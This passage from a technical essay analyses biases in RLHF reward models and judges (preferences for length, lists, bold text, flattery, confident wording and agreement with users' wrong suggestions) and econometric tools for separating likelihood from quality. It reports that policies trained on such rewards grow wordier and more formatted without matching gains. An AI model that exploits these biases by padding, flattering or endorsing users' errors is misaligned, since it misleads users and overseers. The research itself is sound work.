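This changes a weighted-sum score by $-(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$. Padded responses lose their advantage if padding used to raise the score ($w\cdot p$ is positive), and lose their disadvantage if it used to lower the score ($w\cdot p$ is negative). The same procedure can correct both the old bias and its reversal.

The last column of the table shows that it did much of this on the maths problems. The Allen Institute model recovered most of its lost accuracy, while Skywork's Llama model improved by only two points, which could be chance. DeBERTa fell back to about 47%, because it could barely recognise correct solutions without relying on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

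The correction made less difference when reward models picked the best of 64 maths solutions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and no newer model changed by more than 0.2 points. That makes sense, since the newer models already barely responded to ordinary differences in length.

Correcting for length on open-ended questions requires a direction computed from suitable examples. When Fein and colleagues computed a new one from AlpacaEval responses, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-adjusted comparisons, an AI judge preferred the corrected choices to the original ones for four of the five reward models. When the researchers instead applied the maths-based direction to RewardBench 2, DeBERTa's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but the Allen Institute model's rose from 0.37 to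 0.44, because removing a penalty on padding in maths made longer responses score even higher elsewhere.

### Adding one feature at a time

Reward models can overvalue other features besides length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses with added length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one feature at a time. The model then rewrote each result to remove the added feature. Because both versions they compared were rewrites, a preference for the model's rewriting style was less likely to affect the result.

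For each feature, the researchers made 100 pairs, and three people voted on which version in each pair was better. They compared the majority votes with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork data and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models chose the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

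Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For reward models, the conflict rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

Not all of that 39.4% is bias. If a person and a reward model each chose the edited version half the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on half of the pairs even though neither liked the feature more than the other. Similarly, reward models and people chose the flattering version at similar rates but still disagreed on about 41% of pairs. A better measure of bias is the gap between how often reward models and people choose the edited version, which averaged 20.5 percentage points across the features.

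Even this gap measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong. A reward model that always added a hundredth of a point for lists would score the list higher in every otherwise equal pair, but that bonus would rarely outweigh a real difference in quality.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response used lists, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The researchers conclude that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into stronger preferences.

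The explanation is convincing for lists but less so for jargon, where the imbalance is small and the conflict with human preferences is large. All four reward models learned from the same dataset, so the study can't show how models trained on other data would behave. Preferences inherited from the starting models could also contribute.

The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on counterfactual pairs. They looked for training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They kept the original winner, so the new pair taught the reward model that the feature doesn't make a worse response better. Conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

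Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, where conflict fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists and flattery more than people did, so training against these features pushed the models too far the other way.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than vagueness because a researcher can remove it without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Lists to Emojis* with 200 responses for each type of formatting. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge and three reward models built on Llama 3 8B preferred the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

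| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 |

All four favoured bold text, but they disagreed sharply about emojis. The three reward models come from the same model family, so a general preference inherited from Llama can't explain that difference by itself.

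It takes very little data to create such a preference. The researchers first removed every training pair that contained the relevant formatting, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the response with lists won, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, and the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold raised the preference for it from 57.5% to 88%. The policies trained on these rewards used more formatting, especially when they trained on fresh samples of their own writing.

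The reward model behind the 57.5% figure had seen no bold text in its preference data. It started from an instruction-tuned Llama model that uses bold heavily, so it may have inherited some of its preference for bold. But with 200 pairs the margin of error is about 7 points, so this is weak evidence.

In more recent data, people seem to have a real but modest preference for formatting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Their Bradley–Terry regression has a separate term for each chatbot, so bold text doesn't automatically appear popular just because a chatbot that writes good answers also uses it often.

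With controls for other formatting, length and language, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which is a win rate of about 53% in an otherwise even comparison. Emojis added about 3% to the odds, and lists had no clear effect. The advantage of bold text was 16% when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3% when they voted after several. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so this difference doesn't show that longer conversations make them care less about formatting.

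### Confident and agreeable answers

People also seem to check confident text less carefully. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first published in 2023, used hidden instructions to make chatbots write more or less assertively. When checked against the authors' own careful annotations of a sample, crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in assertive responses. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), though that could be partly because better responses sound more assertive.

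Later tests found that reward models heavily penalize expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated directly. The added words lowered the reward models' accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. Even when the same wrong answer was given with and without the hedge, reward models usually scored the confident version higher. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of cases.

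Removing a direction for hedging, as was done for length, brought the accuracy penalty to within 4 points of zero for all five reward models. After the correction, the models still tended to prefer a direct answer when they could identify the correct one, and most preferred a hedged answer when they couldn't. A similar correction for explicit confidence labels ("low", "medium" or "high") was less reliable. It raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, but at the same strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama model.

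The correction didn't work for agreement with users. On questions that the reward models would otherwise have got right, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. With Skywork's Qwen3 8B model on one set of questions, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 57% to 17%. The reward models' scores also depended on an answer's position in a list of options, and the correction reduced that bias in only some of the models.

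### Do rewards follow particular models' styles?

Fein and colleagues also measured whether rewards go with likelihood under particular language models. They took 4,800 responses written by 24 models and calculated how probable each was under ten instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They divided the log-likelihood by the number of bytes instead of tokens, because the ten models split text into tokens differently. For each model $m$, they then computed

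$$\Delta s_m=s_m-\operatorname{median}_{k\neq m}(s_k)$$

where $s_m$ is the log-likelihood per byte under model $m$. Text that all ten models find easy to predict doesn't get a high value. The value is high only if $m$ finds the text easier to predict than the other models do, so the researchers treat it as a measure of similarity to $m$'s style.

The correlations between this measure and reward were mostly weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in size for each reward model, though some were larger. All five reward models favoured text that was relatively likely under Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.05.

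A simple preference for the starting model's text would not produce this pattern. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 for Qwen3 8B itself, but 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 0.6B had a slightly negative correlation for its own starting model. The DeBERTa reward model also favoured Qwen2.5-like text, even though DeBERTa doesn't come from any of the ten models and the reward model is older than Qwen2.5. The shared preference probably comes from something in the text, such as quality, length or formatting.

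The measure also can't estimate $\alpha$, because it removes the part of predictability that all the models share, and the analysis doesn't hold quality fixed. Fein and colleagues think the correlations reflect model-written text in preference data, and that removing a single direction can't correct them. Their evidence that one direction isn't enough is mixed. A simple classifier could partly detect style from $h$, but after they removed one direction, it did little better than chance for four of the five reward models.

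### When length and structure are real quality

A preference for longer or more structured answers isn't necessarily a mistake, because a complete answer often needs more words and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, and one of their results shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. When they balanced the general-question data by length, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. Length had provided most of the signal that predicted those choices, although this doesn't show whether the raters preferred the added content or the length itself.

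The French votes fit the idea that length is often a proxy for completeness. In comparisons of shorter answers, a length advantage of one standard deviation went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6% in comparisons of longer answers. We would expect this if very short answers leave out things people need and extra words matter less once an answer is complete.

Zilinskas and colleagues also found that adjusting a ranking for style, as some leaderboards now do, didn't make it agree better with tests of ability. The correlation with a broad index of capabilities was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all the measured features. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within the margin of error. Tests of ability don't measure how clear an answer is, so these results can't show whether style is part of quality, but they give no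 sign that the adjustment removed only noise.

The defence fails where the extra length or formatting clearly adds nothing, as in RM-Bench, where it accompanies the wrong answer. Results from training also suggest that reward models favour length that adds little quality. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with a reward model built on Mistral 7B, Qwen's average response grew from 274 to 331 words, but its quality, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With a version of the reward model edited to rely less on surface features, responses averaged 285 words and scored 4.53. For a small Llama model, quality was the same with both reward models, but responses were 27 words shorter with the edited one.

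A feature's value can also depend on the rest of the response. In a dataset of human preferences, Oprea and Bâra (*Preference learning in shades of gray*, 2026) found that features such as length had weak effects alone but influenced predictions in combination. A fixed bonus or penalty for each extra word therefore can't capture raters' preferences about length.

### The same bias can change sign

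A preference for length can look like a preference for either likely or unlikely text, depending on how the researcher measures likelihood. The HelpSteer analysis gives the formula $\hat\alpha\approx\alpha+c\,g$, where $c$ is the bonus the reward model gives a feature such as length, and $g$ is how much that feature increases with likelihood under the chosen measure. If changing the measure reverses the sign of $g$, the spurious term $c\,g$ changes sign too.

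A reward model could ignore likelihood and still score the 200-token answer from the first section 0.5 points above the 20-token one. In the case where the opening is harder to predict, the long answer's total log-likelihood is 216 lower, so the apparent $\alpha$ is $0.5/(-216)$, or about −0.002. Its per-token log-likelihood is 0.72 higher, which gives an apparent $\alpha$ of about +0.69. This per-token estimate is larger than the estimates from human ratings, even though the true effect is zero.

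When responses differ in formatting, the sign of the likelihood effect can depend on which model computes the likelihood. Suppose a plain answer has 200 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.8 per token under an instruction-tuned model and −1.2 under its base model. Bold text adds 20 marker tokens. If these average −0.3 under the instruction-tuned model and −3.0 under the base model, the answer's average rises to about −0.75 under the former and falls to about −1.36 under the latter. A reward model that gives bold text higher scores would then show a positive likelihood effect under the instruction-tuned model and a negative one under the base model.

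These numbers are made up, but there is some evidence for the difference. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B used far more bold text and lists than a version that another team only fine-tuned on example answers. But base models have also seen plenty of Markdown, and once a response contains one bold heading, the next is easier to predict. The study's pairs differ only in formatting, so a researcher could measure the effect by computing the likelihood of both versions under a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart.

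Likelihood also doesn't seem to explain all the style preferences at once. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured both vague answers and answers full of jargon. Vague claims are probably easier to predict than specific ones, but technical terms are probably harder to predict, so a general preference for likely text would tend to favour vagueness and count against jargon.

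Human voters' preference for varied vocabulary, one of their most consistent, may favor less likely text. In the French data, a response had 17% higher odds of winning when its vocabulary, measured within 50-word stretches, was one standard deviation more varied than the other response's. This was a larger increase than for bold text or length. Repeated words are generally easier to predict than new ones, so a preference for variety should lower the estimated $\alpha$. Length probably raised the estimate of 0.57, but if the HelpSteer raters shared these tastes, their preference for varied vocabulary, and perhaps for formatting, would have offset some of that increase.

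## How can constants in a choice model separate likelihood from quality?

A choice model can include a constant for each source of text, such as each chatbot, to represent that source's average appeal. These constants can keep the analysis from attributing other differences between sources to likelihood. But they can't show how much of a source's appeal is due to quality, and they don't help with differences among one chatbot's own responses. Handling those differences requires better comparisons, such as between a response and a rewrite with the same meaning.

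Economists developed these constants to study choices like whether to drive or take the train. Using them to measure a likelihood effect in reward models is still a proposal, although two chatbot leaderboards already use nearly the same regression to control for length and formatting.

### Random utility and the logit model

In a random utility model, every option has a utility, which is its value to the chooser, and the chooser takes the option with the highest one. A researcher can measure only some of what determines utility and treats the rest as random:

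$$U_i=c_i+w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ lists the measured attributes of option $i$, such as travel time and cost, $w$ holds their weights, $c_i$ is the alternative-specific constant, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The standard version of the model goes back to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). McFadden used such models to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system before it opened, as Koyejo recounts in lecture slides on choice models.

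With the same Gumbel noise as in the first section, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$P_i=\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}},\qquad V_i=c_i+w\cdot x_i$$

This is the logit model. With two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, and utility plays the part of reward.

EPFL's *BisonBiogeme*, a tutorial for a statistics program, applies the model to a choice between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed line. Suppose the car and the train took equally long and cost the same, but most people drove. Time and cost couldn't explain that, so the car would get a higher constant. SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* describes the constant as the average effect of everything the model leaves out, which here might include comfort, privacy and not having to wait.

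The data can't determine all three constants because adding 1 to each leaves the probabilities unchanged, as it does with reward scores. The tutorial therefore fixes Swissmetro's constant at zero. The car's constant is then its average appeal relative to Swissmetro at equal time and cost, so the zero doesn't mean Swissmetro has no appeal.

Including a full set of constants also forces the model's predicted shares to match the observed ones. Bierlaire, in *Maximum likelihood estimation*, derives the condition that the best-fitting weights satisfy for each attribute $k$:

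$$\sum_n\sum_i y_{in}\,x_{ink}=\sum_n\sum_i P_n(i)\,x_{ink}$$

where $y_{in}$ is 1 if person $n$ chose option $i$ and 0 otherwise. A constant is just the weight on an attribute that equals 1 for one option and 0 for all the others. For the train's constant, the left side counts the people who took the train, and the right side adds up their predicted probabilities of taking it, along with everyone else's. If 200 of 1,000 travellers took the train, the predicted probabilities must average 20%. This match is automatic, so it is no evidence that the model is right. Its value is that the weights on time and cost no longer have to account for the train's overall popularity.

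Without constants, a choice model can badly misestimate those weights. *The Use of Alternative Specific Constants in Choice Modeling* (Tardiff, 1978) gives an example in which 10% of men and 10% of women take the bus. A logit model with a constant correctly finds that sex has no effect. A model without one has to predict 50% for men, because they are coded as 0, and gives being a woman a weight of −2.2. In a second example, 20% of men and 50% of women take the bus, and the model without a constant finds no effect of sex.

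Tardiff also proves that, in general, leaving out constants that belong in the model biases the other weights, however much data the researcher has. The bias can go in either direction. Including unnecessary constants causes no such bias in large samples.

### Constants for text

Travellers choose among the same few options every day, but nearly every chatbot response is a unique string that appears in only one or two comparisons, too few to estimate a constant for each response. Such a constant would also absorb the entire effect of likelihood, because a response has only one log-likelihood under a given base model. Travel time doesn't have this problem, because the same train journey takes different travellers different amounts of time.

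A researcher can instead attach constants to classes of response, such as all those by one model (the generator), all those displayed first, or all those that follow a certain template. Log-likelihood then enters as an attribute with its own weight, $\alpha$. If response 1 appears first, the log-odds that it beats response 2 are

$$c_{g_1}-c_{g_2}+\delta+\alpha\,(\bar\ell_1-\bar\ell_2)+w\cdot(x_1-x_2)$$

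where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the generators, $\delta$ is the advantage of appearing first, $\bar\ell$ is per-token log-likelihood, and $x$ contains other attributes such as length. One generator's constant is fixed at zero, and so is the constant for the second position.

Choice models commonly use class constants when the options are too numerous or too poorly documented to each have their own. *Theory-Driven Network Backbones for Bipartite Projections* (2026) models which kinds of amphora reached which historical consumption sites. It gives one constant to each of 12 combinations of production region and product, fixes one at zero, and estimates the other 11 along with the effect of transport time.

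When both responses come from the same generator, its constant cancels. The HelpSteer regression used responses from a single model, so adding generator constants wouldn't change its estimate of 0.57. The constants matter when a dataset pairs responses from different chatbots, so the regression on the French votes had a term for each chatbot.

The constant for position, $\delta$, is the easiest to interpret. If researchers randomise the order, the first response is on average no better than the second, so $\delta$ measures bias. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 88% of the time has a $\delta$ of about 2. The constants for generators are harder to interpret because generators can differ in quality, so their constants can reflect quality as well as bias.

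The classes also have to be narrow enough. Tardiff shows that when several options have different true constants, giving them one shared constant causes the same kind of bias as omitting constants. Suppose chatbot A is better than chatbot B at code but not at poetry, and its lead in likelihood is also larger for code. With one constant per chatbot, the regression would attribute part of the effect of A's coding skill to likelihood. Separate constants for code and poetry would prevent this but require more data.

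### A worked example

Suppose a researcher collects pairs of equally long responses and randomizes their display order. In each pair, one response has a per-token log-likelihood 0.5 higher than the other, a figure invented for this example.

| Source of the likelier response | Source of the other response | Likelier response wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | Chatbot A | 57% | 0.28 |
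| Chatbot A | Chatbot B | 65% | 0.62 |

In the first row, A's constant cancels, so $0.5\,\alpha=0.28$ and $\alpha$ is about 0.56. In the second row, $0.5\,\alpha+c_A=0.62$ if B's constant is fixed at zero, so $c_A$ is about 0.34. Using only the second row and ignoring the constant would give an $\alpha$ of $0.62/0.5$, or 1.24, more than twice the estimate from the first row. The error equals the omitted constant divided by the gap in likelihood, as in Tardiff's bus example, where the gap is 1.

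Pooling the two kinds of pair doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of each and no constant, the estimate is 0.89, and the model predicts that the likelier response wins 61% of the time in both rows. Both predictions are wrong by four percentage points.

When B's response is the likelier one by 0.5, the model with a constant gives log-odds of $0.28 - 0.34 = -0.06$, so it predicts that the likelier response will win about 49% of the time. Without a constant, an $\alpha$ of 1.24 predicts 65%. If the observed rate were far from 49%, a single $\alpha$ and a single constant wouldn't describe the scorer, perhaps because likelihood matters more for one chatbot's text than for the other's.

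To separate the two terms, the researcher needs either pairs from the same chatbot or gaps of different sizes. If every comparison were between A and B, with A always ahead by exactly 0.5, any split of the 0.62 would fit equally well. The researcher also needs many pairs, because even with 1,000 in each row, the 95% margins of error are about 0.25 for $\alpha$ and 0.18 for the constant. A reward model's difference in scores is already a log-odds, so the researcher can regress it directly and get much more precise estimates than by counting wins.

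### How two leaderboards use the same regression

AlpacaEval, the leaderboard with an AI judge, compares each chatbot with a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. The judge's preference for long answers affected the rankings, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They model the log-odds that chatbot $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

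$$\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The $\theta$ terms are generator constants. The second term measures the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function makes extra length matter less once the difference is large. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

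To test the correction, they told chatbots to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates as percentages.

| Chatbot | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
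| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |

The correction almost eliminated the difference for Mixtral and reduced it from 41 to 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo. For the other two chatbots in the table, the difference fell by only 2 to 3 points. Some of the remaining difference may reflect quality, since a chatbot told to be concise can leave out something useful.

In the corrected rankings, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, Mistral Large 10 and Claude 3 Opus 5, while the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models in common the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Length can still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by asking for different lengths.

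Replacing length with log-likelihood would turn this into a regression for the likelihood effect. AlpacaEval removes the effect of length to make its ranking fair, whereas the aim here is to measure the effect of likelihood. AlpacaEval also puts a small penalty on $\phi$, so that a model developer can't truncate bad answers and have the regression attribute their poor results to length. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but a similar penalty on $\alpha$ would pull the estimate toward zero.

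Chatbot Arena applies the idea to human votes. Its style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, adds four features to the usual Bradley–Terry regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The log-odds of a win are the difference between two chatbots' constants plus a weighted sum of the differences in style. For length, the feature is

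$$\frac{\text{len}_A-\text{len}_B}{\text{len}_A+\text{len}_B}$$

so that 20 extra tokens count for much more between short answers than between long ones. The feature is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

Among the chatbots of 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models after this adjustment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a far larger effect than formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone to the features.

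Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. For example, an answer that explains each step of a reasoning question is both longer and more likely to be right. The page on sentiment control gives a similar warning about positive tone, and a regression on likelihood would need the same one.

### When a prior probability acts as a constant

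In the models so far, a constant stands for average appeal. It can also come from limited attention. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), study a chooser who doesn't know the options' payoffs and can learn about them at a cost. The chooser decides what to learn, weighing better choices against the effort. The cost is $\lambda$ times the average reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. They prove that the best strategy leads to a logit model with an extra weight for each option:

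$$P_i(v)=\frac{e^{(v_i+\omega_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{(v_j+\omega_j)/\lambda}}$$

where $v_i$ is option $i$'s true payoff and $\omega_i$ depends on what the chooser believed beforehand. Options that looked promising at first get a higher weight, whatever their true payoffs.

The weight turns out to be the logarithm of a probability. Let $p_i$ be how often the chooser picks option $i$ on average over all the payoffs it might have. The information cost then equals $\lambda$ times the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities at the true payoffs and $p$. So for each set of payoffs, the chooser maximises

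$$\sum_i P_i\,v_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$$

This is the RLHF objective from the first section, with $v$ for reward, $\lambda$ for $\beta$ and $p$ for the reference model. The solution must have the same form too:

$$P_i(v)=\frac{p_i\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Comparing the two formulas gives $\omega_i=\lambda\log p_i$. In the log-odds, $\log p_i$ is added to $v_i/\lambda$, like an alternative-specific constant. Zeng and colleagues present the KL-regularised version as a model of "perturbed utility", in which the penalty may represent a limited capacity to process information.

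The match in form doesn't mean that raters use a language model's probabilities. In RLHF, earlier training fixes the reference model, whereas $p$ comes from the chooser's own beliefs and costs. If a rater's $p$ were a base model's distribution over whole responses, total log-likelihood would have a coefficient of 1. The rater would then almost certainly choose the more likely of the two answers in the first section, whose totals differed by 216, despite any realistic difference in quality.

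A weaker version is more believable. Raters may at first presume that a familiar-looking answer is probably fine, and read on only if it seems worth the effort. Matějka and McKay show that the weights drop out when the options look alike beforehand. So in a blind comparison with random order, the presumption would have to come from features a rater notices at a glance, such as length, formatting or a standard opening.

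If this explanation is right, raters in a hurry should give likelihood more weight relative to correctness, because choices depend less on true payoffs and more on prior beliefs when information is harder to get. If raters instead just enjoyed familiar text, that enjoyment would be part of $v$, and in this model haste would shrink its weight and the weight on correctness by the same proportion. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by randomly assigning raters different time limits.

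Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, shows more generally how to separate preferences from information costs. The method requires one measured characteristic that changes the payoff and another that changes only how hard it is to learn about the payoff, both unrelated to individual tastes. Wang applies it to workers choosing short tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where pay varies and some job descriptions are clearer than others. The model puts the average probability of taking a task at 2.6% with the estimated information costs, and at 12.9% if workers knew exactly what each task involved. A researcher who ignored information costs would mistake much of the workers' reluctance for dislike of the work. Ratings of chatbot responses could likewise reflect what raters didn't check as well as what they value.

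### What a constant can hide

In the worked example, chatbot A's constant of 0.34 may mean that its answers are more accurate, clearer or better formatted, or that the scorer favors its style. It could also combine a quality advantage of 0.50 with a style penalty of 0.16. The regression gives the same result in every case. Similarly, the amphora study leaves open whether a region's constant reflects production capacity, institutional support, taste or something else.

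Constants can also outweigh the measured attributes. *Magnitude of mode constants in transit mode choice* found that, for passengers who walk to the station, constants made up about 41% to 65% of total utility in models of Philadelphia and Washington. Such models can fail to reflect changes in comfort, reliability or safety, because the constant contains their average effect. A chatbot's constant would have the same problem if the developer released a new version with a different style.

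A generator's constant can also absorb part of the likelihood effect. Suppose the scorer favours text that is likely under its own weights, but the researcher measures likelihood with a different base model. If those measurements capture little of what makes A's text likely under the scorer, A's constant will include the part they leave out. A low estimate of $\alpha$ alongside a high constant therefore doesn't prove that likelihood is unimportant.

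The opposite error is still possible within a single generator. The constants cancel when two answers come from the same chatbot, but a difference in clarity between the answers doesn't. In the worked example, the 57% win rate could come entirely from quality, in which case the $\alpha$ of 0.56 would overstate the bias, as 1.24 does.

### Matching and rewriting

Comparing only responses from the same generator that have equal scores on several aspects of quality can reduce that problem. The HelpSteer analysis matched on correctness alone. Matching on coherence as well would remove more of the difference in quality, but fewer pairs would qualify, and a preference for predictable text may already have influenced the scores.

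When several judges evaluate the same responses, a researcher can give each response its own constant, because its likelihood varies between judges, as travel time varies between travellers. The constant absorbs the quality that all the judges recognise, and $\alpha$ measures whether a judge supports a response more when that judge assigns it a higher likelihood. *Who Judges Matters* compares judges at the level of model families, and this method extends the comparison to single responses. The method assumes that likelihood affects all judges equally, and it can't separate a preference for probable text from other tastes that correlate with a judge's own probabilities.

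Rewriting an existing response gives the researcher more control, provided that only the wording changes. The content has less room to drift than it did in Zephyr's stories, which became less coherent at higher sampling temperatures. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite human-written documents at various temperatures. They then measured the relevance scores that retrievers, models that rank documents for a search query, assigned to each version. With the retriever ANCE, average relevance fell as average perplexity rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. Human annotators found smaller differences in quality among the rewrites than between the rewrites and the originals. But Wang and colleagues accept that even subtle changes in meaning could bias an estimate of the causal effect.

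Showing that two versions are equally good takes more work than failing to find a difference. A researcher needs about 1,500 independent judgements to establish that people's preference for one version is within 2.5 percentage points of an even split. If human raters favour predictable text, their overall preference is the wrong test. Having them check specific things, such as whether both versions contain the same facts and instructions, would be better.

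Separating likelihood from quality is partly easier for tasks with checkable answers. Renaming the variables in a program can make it less predictable, and the researcher can run the program to confirm that it still works. The new names should be as informative as the old ones, because readability still matters. In a mathematical proof, steps that don't depend on each other can be reordered. If a reward model still gave the less predictable version a lower score, that score would be hard to justify. The result would apply to code or mathematics, but not necessarily to advice or fiction.

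### Instrumental variables

Researchers who can't hold quality fixed sometimes look for an instrumental variable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines this as something that changes the treatment without directly changing the outcome. Here the treatment is likelihood and the outcome is the score. A good instrument would raise the likelihood of some responses for reasons unrelated to their quality.

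*Perplexity Trap* uses a document's source, human or Llama 2, as its instrument. Llama 2's rewrites have lower perplexity than the human originals, and Wang and colleagues assume that the two versions mean the same thing. They first predict each document's perplexity from its source alone, then measure how relevance scores change with the predicted perplexity. Of 18 estimates across six retrievers and three datasets, 10 were statistically significant, and all 10 were negative, meaning lower perplexity raised the score. Two of the other eight were positive.

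With only two sources, this procedure reduces to a simple ratio:

$$\frac{\text{average score of rewrites}-\text{average score of originals}}{\text{average perplexity of rewrites}-\text{average perplexity of originals}}$$

The ratio treats the whole difference in score as an effect of perplexity. If the rewrites are also clearer, shorter or closer to the wording of typical queries, the estimate includes those effects too. The significant results are good evidence that several retrievers favour rewritten text, but they support perplexity as the cause only if rewriting changed nothing else that affects the score.

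The same method would give the wrong answer in the worked example. Chatbot A's text leads by 0.5 in likelihood and 0.62 in log-odds, so the method would give 0.62/0.5 = 1.24. Using the generator as an instrument assumes that its constant is zero, and the constants were meant to avoid that assumption.

A more convincing instrument would change the model and keep the text fixed. A researcher could take two copies of a base model and briefly train one on a random half of a set of texts, making those texts more probable under that copy. The researcher would then train a reward model from each copy on identical preference data and compare their scores for the same texts. Quality couldn't explain a systematic difference, because both reward models would be scoring the same words. The extra training might also teach the copy other things, such as a link between certain topics and good writing, so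 the texts should be varied and contain no judgements about quality. This design would measure only what a reward model inherits from its base model, so studying human raters would require a separate experiment.

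## How does the set of responses compared or read distort the learned reward?

A reward model can score probable text too high or too low even if raters care only about quality. This can result from which responses developers choose to compare or how much of each response raters choose to read. Pairing good text with samples from a language model makes probable text score too low, while uneven reading can cause either error.

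Economists model this kind of problem with consideration sets. A consideration set contains the options that a chooser actually weighs, which may be fewer than those available. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use a two-stage formula that goes back to Charles Manski's work in 1977:

$$\Pr(i)=\sum_{C\ni i}\Pr(C)\,\Pr(i\mid C)$$

Here $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the chooser considers the set $C$, and $\Pr(i\mid C)$ is the chance of picking option $i$ from that set. The sum covers every set that contains $i$. Suppose a shopper picks tea over coffee 80% of the time when she considers both, but half the time she notices only the coffee. She buys tea on 40% of her trips, so her purchases suggest that she prefers coffee. The logit model in the previous section is the special case where every chooser considers every option.

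### Sampling two responses and then judging them

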